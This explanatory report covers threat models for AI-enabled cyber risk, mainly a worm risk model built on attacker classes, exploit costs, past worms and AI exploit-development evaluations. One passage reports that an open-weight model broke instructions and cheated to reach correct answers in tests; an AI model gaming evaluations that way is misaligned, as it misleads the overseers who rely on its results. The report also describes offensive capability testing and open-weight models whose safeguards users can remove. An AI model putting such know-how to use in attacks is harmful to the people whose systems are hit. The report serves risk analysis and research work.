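# Threat models for AI-enabled cyber risk and how they estimate economic costs

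## What a threat model for AI-enabled cyber risk is

A threat model for AI-enabled cyber risk is a structured account of how an AI capability, such as finding software flaws, could lead to harm, and of how likely and how large that harm would be. AI companies and government institutes already test models for hacking skill, but they find it much harder to estimate damage from the results. A threat model is a tool for making that estimate.

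On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network it has built. The network has stronger security controls than an earlier one the institute used, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The result is a clear enough measure of skill, but it would help an insurer very little in pricing the risk. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not reproduce what a member of the public could get out of them. A simulated network also cannot show how many people would want to attack a real one or what the victims would lose.

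Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) had already argued, in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, that benchmarks cover only part of a risk analysis. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. Benchmark developers identify a hazard, and a high score is some evidence of frequency because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but the score doesn't measure the consequences.

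Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Several studies had found that language models write good phishing emails. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry count of phishing rose gradually until March 2023, then fell suddenly when a service that gave away web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that difficulty writing emails probably never held phishers back. They also cite the security researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers write clumsy emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case a test of fluent writing measures the wrong skill.

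Those figures are early, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that slow adoption would produce the same pattern. By November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, listed AI-made phishing content among the ways AI magnifies attacks (*AI and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The phishing case suggests that a model can be very good at one step of an attack while losses stay flat, because attackers lack something else they need, but it is poor evidence for the broader claim that AI leaves crime unchanged.

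### Two meanings of the term

The most detailed public attempt to close this gap for one kind of attack is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. The paper uses "threat model", nearly synonymously with "risk model", to mean an account of how a capability could lead to harm and how likely and large that harm would be.

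Security engineers use the term more narrowly. The glossary entry *threat modeling*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a particular thing, such as a piece of data, an application or a host computer. A hospital's security team would list who might want its patient records, how they might get in, and the defences on each route. The team starts with a known target and ends with a list of things to fix. An analyst of AI risk starts with a capability and no particular victim, has to consider every attacker who might use it, and ends with a probability and a sum of money.

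*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (NIST AI 800-1), recommends that developers write down four things before they train a model: who might misuse it, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model would help with each task, and what the harm would be. Estimates of likelihood and impact come afterwards. The chain matters because an attack usually fails if one task fails, and a model may help with only some of the tasks. Attackers may also already have tools that do the job better, so the institute counts only marginal risk, the risk that the new model adds.

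In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) similarly split the work into building a scenario and then putting numbers on its steps. They wrote the paper for SaferAI, a research group whose cyber models link benchmark scores to yearly damage. They criticize the big AI companies' safety frameworks for setting capability thresholds without measuring the risk itself.

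Even if a threat model quantified the risk perfectly, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Halstead and Righetti leave that decision to others.

### The parts of a worm attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to infect, disrupt or take control of a computer. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit are separate skills, and tests do not always cover both. ExploitBench, a benchmark that appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given a vulnerability. A good score does not show whether the model could have found the vulnerability itself.

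A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about. When the vendor finds out, it normally writes a patch, a software update that fixes the flaw. Writing the patch takes time, and users take more time to install it, so attackers can keep using a flaw long after it has stopped being secret.

A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each. Many early worms arrived as email attachments and, once opened, mailed themselves to everyone in the recipient's address book. Others spread without the victim doing anything. The payload is the part of the malware that carries out the attacker's aim after it reaches a computer. The payload of WannaCry, a 2017 worm, encrypted victims' files, apparently to raise ransom money for North Korea.

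### Four choices that fix the scope

"AI-enabled cyberattack" is too broad a category to quantify. Halstead and Righetti narrow it by specifying the type of attack, the capability that makes it possible, the attacker and the outcome. They take these four elements from the cyber appendix of NIST's draft, though the appendix is looser. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to group attackers by motive and sophistication, look for scenarios with serious consequences, and then ask which model capabilities would remove an attacker's current bottleneck.

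Halstead and Righetti choose the data-damaging worm as the type of attack. Such a worm wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on a large number of computers. The capability is developing what they call elite exploits, which includes both finding the vulnerability and writing the code. An elite exploit runs the attacker's code on a remote machine with an administrator's privileges or higher, works on more than 10 million systems, and needs no action by the victim. An exploit that infects people when they visit a compromised website does not qualify, because visiting is an action. The attacker can be anyone, from a hobbyist to a state. The outcome is more than $1 billion in economic damage, including lost revenue, reduced consumption, repairs and insurers' losses.

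The way analysts estimate losses also depends on the type of attack. For crimes that happen every day, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting from present losses and scaling them. Suppose AI takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's working time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and losses rise by 25% if everything else stays the same. Other things usually change, though. The extra victims may be harder to break into, which would lower the estimate, or quicker attacks may attract new criminals, which would raise it. Large worms are too rare for this method because most years have none, so analysts estimate the probability of an attack and its cost separately.

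Halstead and Righetti's model excludes espionage, whether by states or against companies, and physical damage, such as the damage that Stuxnet, an American and Israeli worm, did to Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It excludes worms that only clog networks or take over computers to send spam later. It also leaves out health and geopolitical costs. For example, Russia released NotPetya, a major 2017 worm, against Ukraine as part of a long campaign of cyber and military attacks, but the model counts only the economic losses. Halstead and Righetti focus on economic losses because they are easier to quantify and depend less on classified information. Their totals therefore understate the harm of any worm that a state uses as a weapon.

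The GovAI model also leaves out worms that change their own code after release, and later developments have weakened this exclusion more than the others. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) described a prototype that learns as it spreads. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models may be only months away from copying themselves between internet-connected devices without human help, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). A worm that could work out a different way into each machine might not need a single exploit that works on ten million of them.

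### Five classes of attacker

An estimate has to distinguish between the attackers who might release a worm, because the most skilled are by far the fewest. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes, using a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, drew up in 2024 to help AI developers protect their models from theft. RAND grades operations by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them, and each grade includes everything below it. An attacker's class is the highest grade of operation they can carry out.

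| Class | Staff and time for one operation | Budget for one operation | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations | 100–1,000 |
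| 4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The numbers in the last column come from a survey with about twenty respondents, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. That is still precise enough to show why the classes matter. Classes 4 and 5 contain a few dozen states. If AI enabled one in a hundred class 2 hackers to do what those states can do, it would add between 100 and 1,000 potential attackers, most of whom would not face the diplomatic pressures that restrain states.

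Halstead and Righetti simplify by counting each state as one attacker, however many hacking teams it runs, and by assuming that everyone in a class is equally skilled. RAND is more careful about differences in skill. It warns that class 3 includes people as different as hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and it rates the most capable attacker in each class. These differences matter for worms because a single author can release one, and the best of 50,000 hackers will be much more skilled than the average.

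Low-skilled attackers already use AI. GAO describes a case from February 2026 in which one such attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, getting into poorly protected devices with stolen passwords. The case falls outside the worm model because the attacker needed no elite exploit, but it suggests that people of modest skill will use such tools when they can get them.

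### Why worms

Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because of the damage past worms have done. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, which plausibly makes them the most damaging cyberattacks ever. They also think modest changes to the code could have made both far worse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had already noted that worms caused several of the costliest attacks in history.

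A threat model also identifies who would carry out an attack. Until about 2005, individuals with little money or skill repeatedly released worms. One of them, ILOVEYOU, infected roughly 50 million systems in 2000. After Microsoft and other companies introduced regular patching and better email filters, these amateurs largely disappeared from the record. Halstead and Righetti interpret this as a loss of ability rather than willingness. If so, AI could bring back this kind of attacker.

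Worms seem to depend on one scarce skill, developing exploits, and this is the reason that ties the case most closely to AI testing. Spying on a government or shutting down a power grid takes many kinds of expertise. A former head of the CIA put the full cost of the Stuxnet operation, including its human agents and mock centrifuges, at $1 billion to $2 billion. A data-damaging worm mostly needs the exploit. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them.

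Halstead and Righetti chose to study worms because they looked unusually dangerous and unusually easy to trace to one capability. These are good reasons, but they also make worms unrepresentative of AI-enabled attacks, so the result can't be scaled up to estimate the cost of cybercrime in general. A low estimate for worms also wouldn't show that a model very good at fraud was low-risk.

### What the numbers rest on

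A threat model is evidence-based when each input rests on a past case, a price, a base rate, an experiment or a recorded judgement that other people can check. The worm model draws on most of these. Its past cases are WannaCry and NotPetya. It uses the prices buyers pay for powerful exploits as a clue to how hard they are to make. Its base rate comes from a list of 21 major cyberattacks compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Seventeen of them are worms, and Halstead and Righetti class four of those worms as data-damaging.

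Ideally, researchers would give moderately skilled hackers an AI model and count how many of them produced an elite exploit. Without such an experiment, Halstead and Righetti assume that a quarter of class 2 attackers succeed after three months of full-time work, and ask what would follow. To fill the remaining gaps, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who have scored very highly in forecasting tournaments. Such judgements are weak evidence, but because they are written down, a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

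An input can also be useful for some purposes but not others. Johansmeyer acknowledges that nobody can verify some of the dollar losses in his list. Halstead and Righetti therefore use the list to see how often worms appeared and who released them, and take their damage figures from other sources.

Halstead and Righetti put numbers on these risks because the alternative is intuition, which has its own biases that are harder to see. They concede that a figure can convey more confidence than the evidence allows and that people tend to rely on it too heavily, and they give wide ranges around their estimates. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can turn out to be wrong. For example, a forecast of a tenfold rise in yearly losses would be hard to defend if losses stayed the same, even though almost any outcome is consistent with a forecast that AI will raise them "significantly".

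All these inputs are used to estimate the expected damage, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by its cost. A 20% chance of a $10 billion attack this year gives an expected damage of $2 billion, although the actual loss would be either $10 billion or, more likely, nothing.

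## Which missing skill AI would have to supply

A bottleneck is the step that stops people who would otherwise go through with an attack. AI raises the risk most when it supplies the skill for that step, because willing attackers already have, or can easily get, everything else. Suppose that releasing a worm takes two tasks, and a hacker has a 0.1% chance of managing one and an 8% chance of managing the other. If the chances are independent, the hacker has a 0.008% chance of managing both. An AI model that made the easier task certain to succeed would raise this to 0.1%, while one that made the harder task certain would raise it to 8%.

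These percentages are Halstead and Righetti's median estimates for a class 2 attacker, an individual professional hacker. The harder task is developing an elite exploit, and the easier one is the rest of the work on a data-damaging worm, such as writing the payload. Halstead and Righetti argue that developing the exploit is much harder than all the other tasks combined. They are less sure that a damaging worm needs an elite exploit.

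The properties of an elite exploit suit a worm. The exploit works without anyone clicking on anything, so the worm can spread without a victim's mistake, and public warnings do little to slow it. It runs code remotely, so the worm can install itself on each new machine. It also provides an administrator's privileges, which let the worm reach backups and system files as well as documents. NotPetya had such privileges and corrupted the records that a computer needs to start up and find its files, so many machines were beyond repair.

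### The 2017 leak

The main evidence for the bottleneck is the Shadow Brokers' leak of tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited an old file-sharing feature of Windows and had every property of an elite exploit. The NSA had developed it by 2012 and used it for spying for at least five years. In early 2017 the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. About 400 million computers were vulnerable before the patch, and many owners put off installing it. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. North Korea used it in WannaCry, released four weeks later on 12 May, and Russia used it in NotPetya, released on 27 June, ten and a half weeks after the leak.

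No similar attack happened in the years without such a leak. Apart from Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms since 2009 in the list of major attacks that Halstead and Righetti use. WannaCry's history fits their argument especially well, because in February 2017 researchers found an early version that could not spread. Its developers therefore seem to have had much of a worm already but not the exploit. Another worm, EternalRocks, appeared a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it.

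NotPetya is weaker evidence. Its developers began work in December 2016 and may have had the stolen exploits by February, before they became public. The exploits helped NotPetya spread, but they were only one part of the attack. The developers reached their first victims by tampering with an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and the worm could also move to patched machines by using passwords it had collected from infected ones.

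Another possible explanation for the timing is that Russia and North Korea could already make elite exploits but saved them for espionage, since an exploit loses most of its value once a worm has exposed it. They lost nothing by using the leaked exploits, because Microsoft had already patched the flaws. Halstead and Righetti think that Russia probably had the ability and that North Korea is less likely to have had it. Elite exploits were scarce either way, but AI could give North Korea a skill it lacked, whereas it would make each exploit less valuable to Russia, so Russia would be more willing to use one in a worm.

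### What elite exploits cost

Exploit prices are a check that does not depend on the events of 2017. On the grey market, brokers buy exploits from hackers and resell them, mostly to governments. Halstead and Righetti put the price of an elite exploit there at $1 million to $7 million, though an appendix to their paper gives a top price of $9 million. Apple and Google pay up to $1 million to anyone who reports a comparable exploit for one of their devices.

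These prices suggest that few hackers can make such exploits. The world has tens of thousands of class 2 hackers, and if even a small share of them could make something worth millions of dollars, many would do so and the price would collapse. High prices alone would be weaker evidence, because they also depend on what an exploit is worth to the buyer. The broker Crowdfense has more than doubled its top offer since 2019. Many security experts attribute the rise to better-protected software, but Halstead and Righetti point out that attackers can also make more money from an exploit than they used to. A failed Google competition is easier to interpret. In 2016 the company offered $200,000 for an exploit that could take over Android phones remotely, and it received no viable entries in six months.

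In 2016 the Shadow Brokers asked for $560 million for their stolen tools and attracted bids of about $1,000. This seems to contradict the points above, but the group had not revealed that it held EternalBlue, losing bidders would not get their money back, and any buyer could expect attention from the police.

Development seems to cost less than these prices. According to press reports, NSA analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, but the number of analysts isn't publicly known. Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost of a year's work for teams of one, three and five people, each paid $130,000 a year, plus 40% for overheads. The total is $182,000 for one person and $910,000 for five, or about $255,000 to $1.3 million in 2026 dollars. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts, and the work is probably harder today, because an attacker would have to chain three or four exploits to do what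 EternalBlue did alone. But Halstead and Righetti also cite a 2017 RAND estimate of only about $30,000 per exploit, although those exploits may have been much weaker.

Halstead and Righetti compare these costs with the $10,000 budget of a class 2 attacker and conclude that such attackers are extremely unlikely to manage an elite exploit. The comparison is shaky because nearly all of the cost is salary, and hackers working alone do not pay themselves one. They lack the ability to do a year of expert work, which AI might supply.

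### Who has made them

Google's Project Zero team keeps a list of zero-days that attackers have used. Halstead and Righetti had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the 287 entries since 2020. It identified four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025 alone. Nobody has validated this count, and it omits exploits that remain secret. Halstead and Righetti trace most of the known cases to states and companies that sell them spyware. If amateurs or ordinary criminals had elite exploits, some would probably have used them noisily enough to appear on the list.

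In 2021 a Chinese state group attacked tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's email servers that the hacker Orange Tsai's team had found. Orange Tsai looks for vulnerabilities to get them fixed and has won several hacking competitions. A few exceptional people can evidently already do much of the work needed for such an attack. The risk from AI depends on whether it could enable thousands of less gifted people to do the same.

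### Why an exploit may not be enough

After April 2017 anyone could download EternalBlue, yet no hobbyist, criminal gang or terrorist group used it to cause damage on the scale of WannaCry. Only two states did, and North Korea's code was full of errors. This is the best evidence that the steps after obtaining an exploit are also hard. However, computer owners were installing the patch, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm would have been effective for only about three months after the leak. An attacker with a new zero-day might have much longer. The episode therefore suggests that less skilled attackers could not build such a worm in three months, but it leaves open whether they could in a year.

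Criminals sell payloads like WannaCry's for about $1,000, so labour is again the main cost, but the amount of labour is very uncertain. North Korea's hackers spent at least three months on the worm. One person working for three months would make it three person-months, which a professional hacker could manage alone. Five people working for five months would make it 25 person-months. The US has indicted three North Koreans over WannaCry, but others may have helped.

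AI could also help with these steps. Writing exploits is harder than writing worms, but both draw on general coding ability, so a model that could write exploits would probably be good at writing worms too. In that case exploit development would still be worth testing for, because it would be the last of the missing skills that AI acquired.

A worm might also work without an elite exploit. Reviewers of the GovAI paper suggested that it could combine several weaker exploits against less common software, infect people through popular websites, or rewrite its own code to evade defences. Past worms give some support to the idea that weaker methods can work. ILOVEYOU reached 50 million systems by relying on people to open an attachment, though email worms are much less likely to succeed now. WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems and NotPetya about 670,000, far fewer than the 10 million that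 an elite exploit must be able to reach.

SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm, infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Only tens of thousands of machines were vulnerable, so its exploit was not elite. An exploit that worked on a million machines would not be elite either, but a worm that used it and spread as thoroughly as Slammer would infect more machines than NotPetya did. Halstead and Righetti accept that AI might make such attacks possible sooner. A company that tested its models only for elite exploits could miss this risk.

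### How capable each class of attacker is

Halstead and Righetti estimated how likely a randomly chosen attacker in each class is to succeed at each task, given 12 months of effort and no further progress in AI. They also asked four cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters for their estimates. The estimates for tasks other than obtaining an elite exploit assume that the attacker already has one.

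| Attacker class | Elite exploit: authors | Elite exploit: experts | Elite exploit: superforecasters | Other tasks: authors | Other tasks: experts | Other tasks: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| 3 | 6% | 1% | 25% | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

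All the figures are medians. They support the claim that the exploit is the harder part, but how much harder depends on the attacker. Halstead and Righetti think class 2 attackers are 80 times as likely to succeed at the other tasks as at the exploit, while the superforecasters think class 3 attackers are only twice as likely. The strongest states can probably do everything already, so AI can add little to their abilities.

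The experts' answers for class 2 fit poorly with the bottleneck argument. Their median is 0% for the other tasks as well as for the exploit. If they are right, a professional hacker given an elite exploit would still not produce a worm unless AI also helped with the other tasks. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and the experts disagreed widely. Some gave class 4 states a 1% to 5% chance of developing an elite exploit, while others put it above 50%.

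Halstead and Righetti's estimates are also not fully independent of their survey. Where they found the evidence ambiguous, they moved their own estimates towards the respondents'. They did this for the exploit skills of classes 3 and 4 and the other skills of classes 1 to 3, so agreement on those figures is not independent confirmation.

### Google DeepMind's cost-based approach

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has looked for bottlenecks by estimating the resources needed for each stage of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard division into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final action. It defines a bottleneck as a stage that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

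"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" covers seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks, chosen based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The attempts show what attackers asked AI to do, such as research published flaws or help with scripts. They are a poorer guide to bottlenecks, because attackers tend to use AI for what it already does well.

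To estimate costs, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and NotPetya. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI, and the researchers valued that time at $500,000 a year. Weaponization, the stage in which attackers prepare their tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks. On average it took 36% of the resources, or about $207,000. Reconnaissance came next, with 19%.

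These results fit the view that building the tools is the hard part, but a stage can be expensive without being beyond an attacker's ability. If AI removed a stage that accounts for 36% of the cost, an attacker with a fixed budget could carry out about 1.6 times as many attacks. For an attacker who could not complete that stage at any price, the same help would make an attack possible. The 10% rule does not distinguish between these cases, so it suits everyday crimes better than rare worms.

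Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges that drew on the bottleneck skills. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and 30% at developing malware, but only 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities. That was a fair reading in early 2025, but the exploit results have changed most since then.

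### Elite Exploit Uplift

Halstead and Righetti can't tell from a score of 11 out of 50 how many hackers could build a worm, so they start from their imagined study. In it, a quarter of class 2 attackers develop elite exploits within three months with the help of the best AI models. Halstead and Righetti call this result Elite Exploit Uplift and date it to the end of 2025.

A study like this would come closer than a benchmark to measuring the chance that a certain kind of attacker succeeds, which is the estimate the threat model requires. Benchmark targets are often simplified, and the testers are usually specialists who may spend far more on computing than a lone hacker could. A study of people would also show how often users fail because of their own decisions, such as picking a hopeless target, believing a model that wrongly reports success, or giving up after two weeks. A comparison group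 without AI would show how much of the success was due to the model.

The study would be difficult to run. If five of 20 participants succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 9% to 49%. Participants who succeeded would have created dangerous exploits for software that millions of people use. Better models might appear before the three months ended.

There is less reason to study people as models become more independent. If a model could produce an elite exploit from a one-line request, the user's skill would hardly matter, and a realistic benchmark of the whole task would produce nearly the same result as a study of people for much less money.

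Elite Exploit Uplift refers to a share of people, which is hard to reconcile with Halstead and Righetti's assumption that everyone in a class is equally capable. A quarter of class 2 attackers is between 2,500 and 25,000 people. If 8% of them could also do the other tasks, between 200 and 2,000 people could build a worm. But if 8% is the chance that the whole class can do the other tasks, there is a 92% chance that nobody in it can. Hackers differ in skill, so treating them as identical probably makes class 2 look less dangerous than it would be.

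### What AI models can do now

Until early 2026, AI models were much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. When Anthropic asked it to write exploits for such flaws, it produced a working one only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In April, Anthropic reported that it had repeated the experiment with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits in 250 attempts (72%) and got part of the way in 29 more.

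None of the 181 was an elite exploit, because a browser exploit normally needs the victim to visit a web page and Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's protections for the test. Two other results are more relevant to worms. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could combine partial exploits into a complete attack, much as modern elite exploits do. The model also developed a remote attack on FreeBSD, an operating system used on some servers, that needed no action by the victim and gave full control of the machine. That exploit met every requirement except reach, since too few computers run FreeBSD.

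Halstead and Righetti found no exploit by Mythos Preview that met all four requirements. They point out that Anthropic's own experts ran the tests with very large computing budgets, and that Anthropic gave the model only to vetted organisations. Still, they could not rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would pass their test.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a stronger model, released in November 2026, that specialises in finding and confirming exploitable flaws. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI has raised its rating of the risk from High to Critical and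 restricts the model to approved customers. The 948 exploits show great skill, but not all of them are necessarily elite, because an exploit can work without being remote or reaching 10 million machines.

Open-weight models matter more for Halstead and Righetti's scenario, which assumes that anyone can use the AI without safeguards. One of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, can already write exploits by studying fixes whose code software makers publish before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that it could produce working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, which a hobbyist could afford. But the exploits needed a click from the victim, and the developer already knew about the flaws, so they were neither elite exploits nor zero-days.

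Test scores for GLM-5.3 need to be interpreted with some care. The security company Irregular recorded some successes in multi-stage attacks, but the model also broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models on a combined index of cyber tests, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

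An even stronger open-weight model has since appeared. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, with Mythos, which Anthropic released in June. The two performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can remove its safeguards, and Moonshot cannot recall it.

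No published evaluation shows that a public or open-weight model has reached Elite Exploit Uplift. Nobody has run the study that would settle the question, and no test has shown moderately skilled people using AI to make an exploit with all four properties. However, an open-weight model can now break into simulated networks at roughly the level that worried Halstead and Righetti. Developing an elite exploit is a different task, so this result does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold, but it does make it unsafe to assume that none has.

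Criminals are also starting to use AI for this kind of work. In May 2026 Google reported what it believed was the first zero-day exploit an attacker had developed with AI, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*. A criminal had planned to use it against many targets, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. The exploit did much less than an elite exploit does. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check some services make after a password.

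### When forecasters expected it

In the summer of 2025, Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents when AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift. The median answer was 2032 for the experts and 2030 for the superforecasters in the body of their report, but 2031 and 2029 in its summary, a difference they do not explain. Either way, both groups expected the capability to be more than three years away. Mythos Preview appeared within about nine months of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative.

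The respondents may have predicted too late a date for the capability, but their damage estimates could still be right. Halstead and Righetti told them to assume that the capability had already arrived when estimating damage, so those estimates do not depend on when they expected it.

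## Who would attack if they could

The second factor, after skill, is willingness, which Halstead and Righetti define as the probability that, over a year, at least one attacker in a class would launch a data-damaging worm if able to. A willingness of 99% for hobbyist hackers means that at least one of about a million hobbyists would almost certainly attack, not that most of them are dangerous.

Most people who would release a worm today cannot build one, so their willingness is hard to observe. Halstead and Righetti therefore study a period when worms were easier to make.

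### Seventeen worms

Their evidence is Johansmeyer's list of major cyberattacks since 1998. It includes only attacks that hit many companies and that a public source estimated had caused more than $800 million in damage. Johansmeyer explains in *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* that he left out attacks on a single company, such as the $1.4 billion breach of the credit agency Equifax.

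Thirteen of the 17 worms on the list appeared between 1999 and 2004. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight of these to individuals in class 1 or 2, though they are confident about only three (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser). A group of Indian hackers released one, and nobody knows who released the other four. Criminal groups released Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. After 2009 the list has only WannaCry and NotPetya, both released by states.

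The dollar figures on the list are unreliable. It puts the damage from two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at $65 billion and $67 billion, which Halstead and Righetti consider far too high. They still trust the downward trend, because a constant exaggeration would inflate the yearly totals without changing the direction of the trend, and they found no reason to think the exaggeration had changed.

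Their own appendix contains such a reason. Many of the early figures come from a security firm called Mi2g, whose estimates imply that damage rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise. Mi2g is the only source for eight of the 24 events on the updated list in Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026). A worm needs claimed damage of at least $800 million to get onto the list, so Mi2g's generous estimates may have added worms from the early 2000s that would not qualify today.

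The trend is probably real despite this objection, because other evidence supports it. Klez infected about 7 million systems and SirCam about 2.3 million, many more than WannaCry or NotPetya. Worms also became harder to make. In 2004 Microsoft made automatic patching the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. A 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti cite, estimated that ILOVEYOU took two weeks of one person's work. In the study's sample, the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

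Costly incidents other than worms still occur. Johansmeyer's updated list has four events from 2023 and 2024, none of them a worm, and Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* reports an increase in small catastrophes.

### Why people released them

Money clearly motivated the creators of four of the 17 worms and may have motivated those of two more. Mimail's creators, for example, used infected computers to attack organisations that fight spam. Two worms clearly had a particular target. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and a group called the Indian Snakes aimed Yaha at Pakistani websites after Pakistani hackers had defaced Indian ones. Johansmeyer suggests in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* that Yaha may be the only case of large-scale cyber war.

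Another four worms may have been attempts to cause damage wherever they spread, though Halstead and Righetti put a question mark beside each. The people who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser seem to have wanted to prove their skill, and Melissa's creator said the damage was an accident. Nobody knows the motive for five worms. Halstead and Righetti see no way these five could have made money, so they assume their creators wanted either to destroy or to show off.

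An attacker's aim predicts the damage poorly, because worms are hard to control. North Korea apparently wanted ransom money from WannaCry and could foresee the wider harm. Russia does not seem to have foreseen that NotPetya would hit Russian companies. Marcus Hutchins, who found the kill switch that stopped WannaCry, has suggested that the worm escaped before its developers meant to release it. The definition of willingness doesn't cover accidental releases.

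The list is better evidence that amateurs would release a worm than that they would release a destructive one. Of the eight worms that probably came from individuals, only ILOVEYOU and SirCam could destroy data. A bug stopped part of SirCam's payload from working. Two such worms between 1998 and 2005 is one every four years. Halstead and Righetti count four to nine "destructively motivated" worms by low-skilled attackers in that period, or one every 0.7 to 1.5 years, but they can only reach that number by including worms that clogged networks without destroying data.

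### What holds attackers back

Prison is the main deterrent for individuals, but it has not deterred everyone. The man who wrote the Melissa virus pleaded guilty in 1999, and the ILOVEYOU worm appeared the following year.

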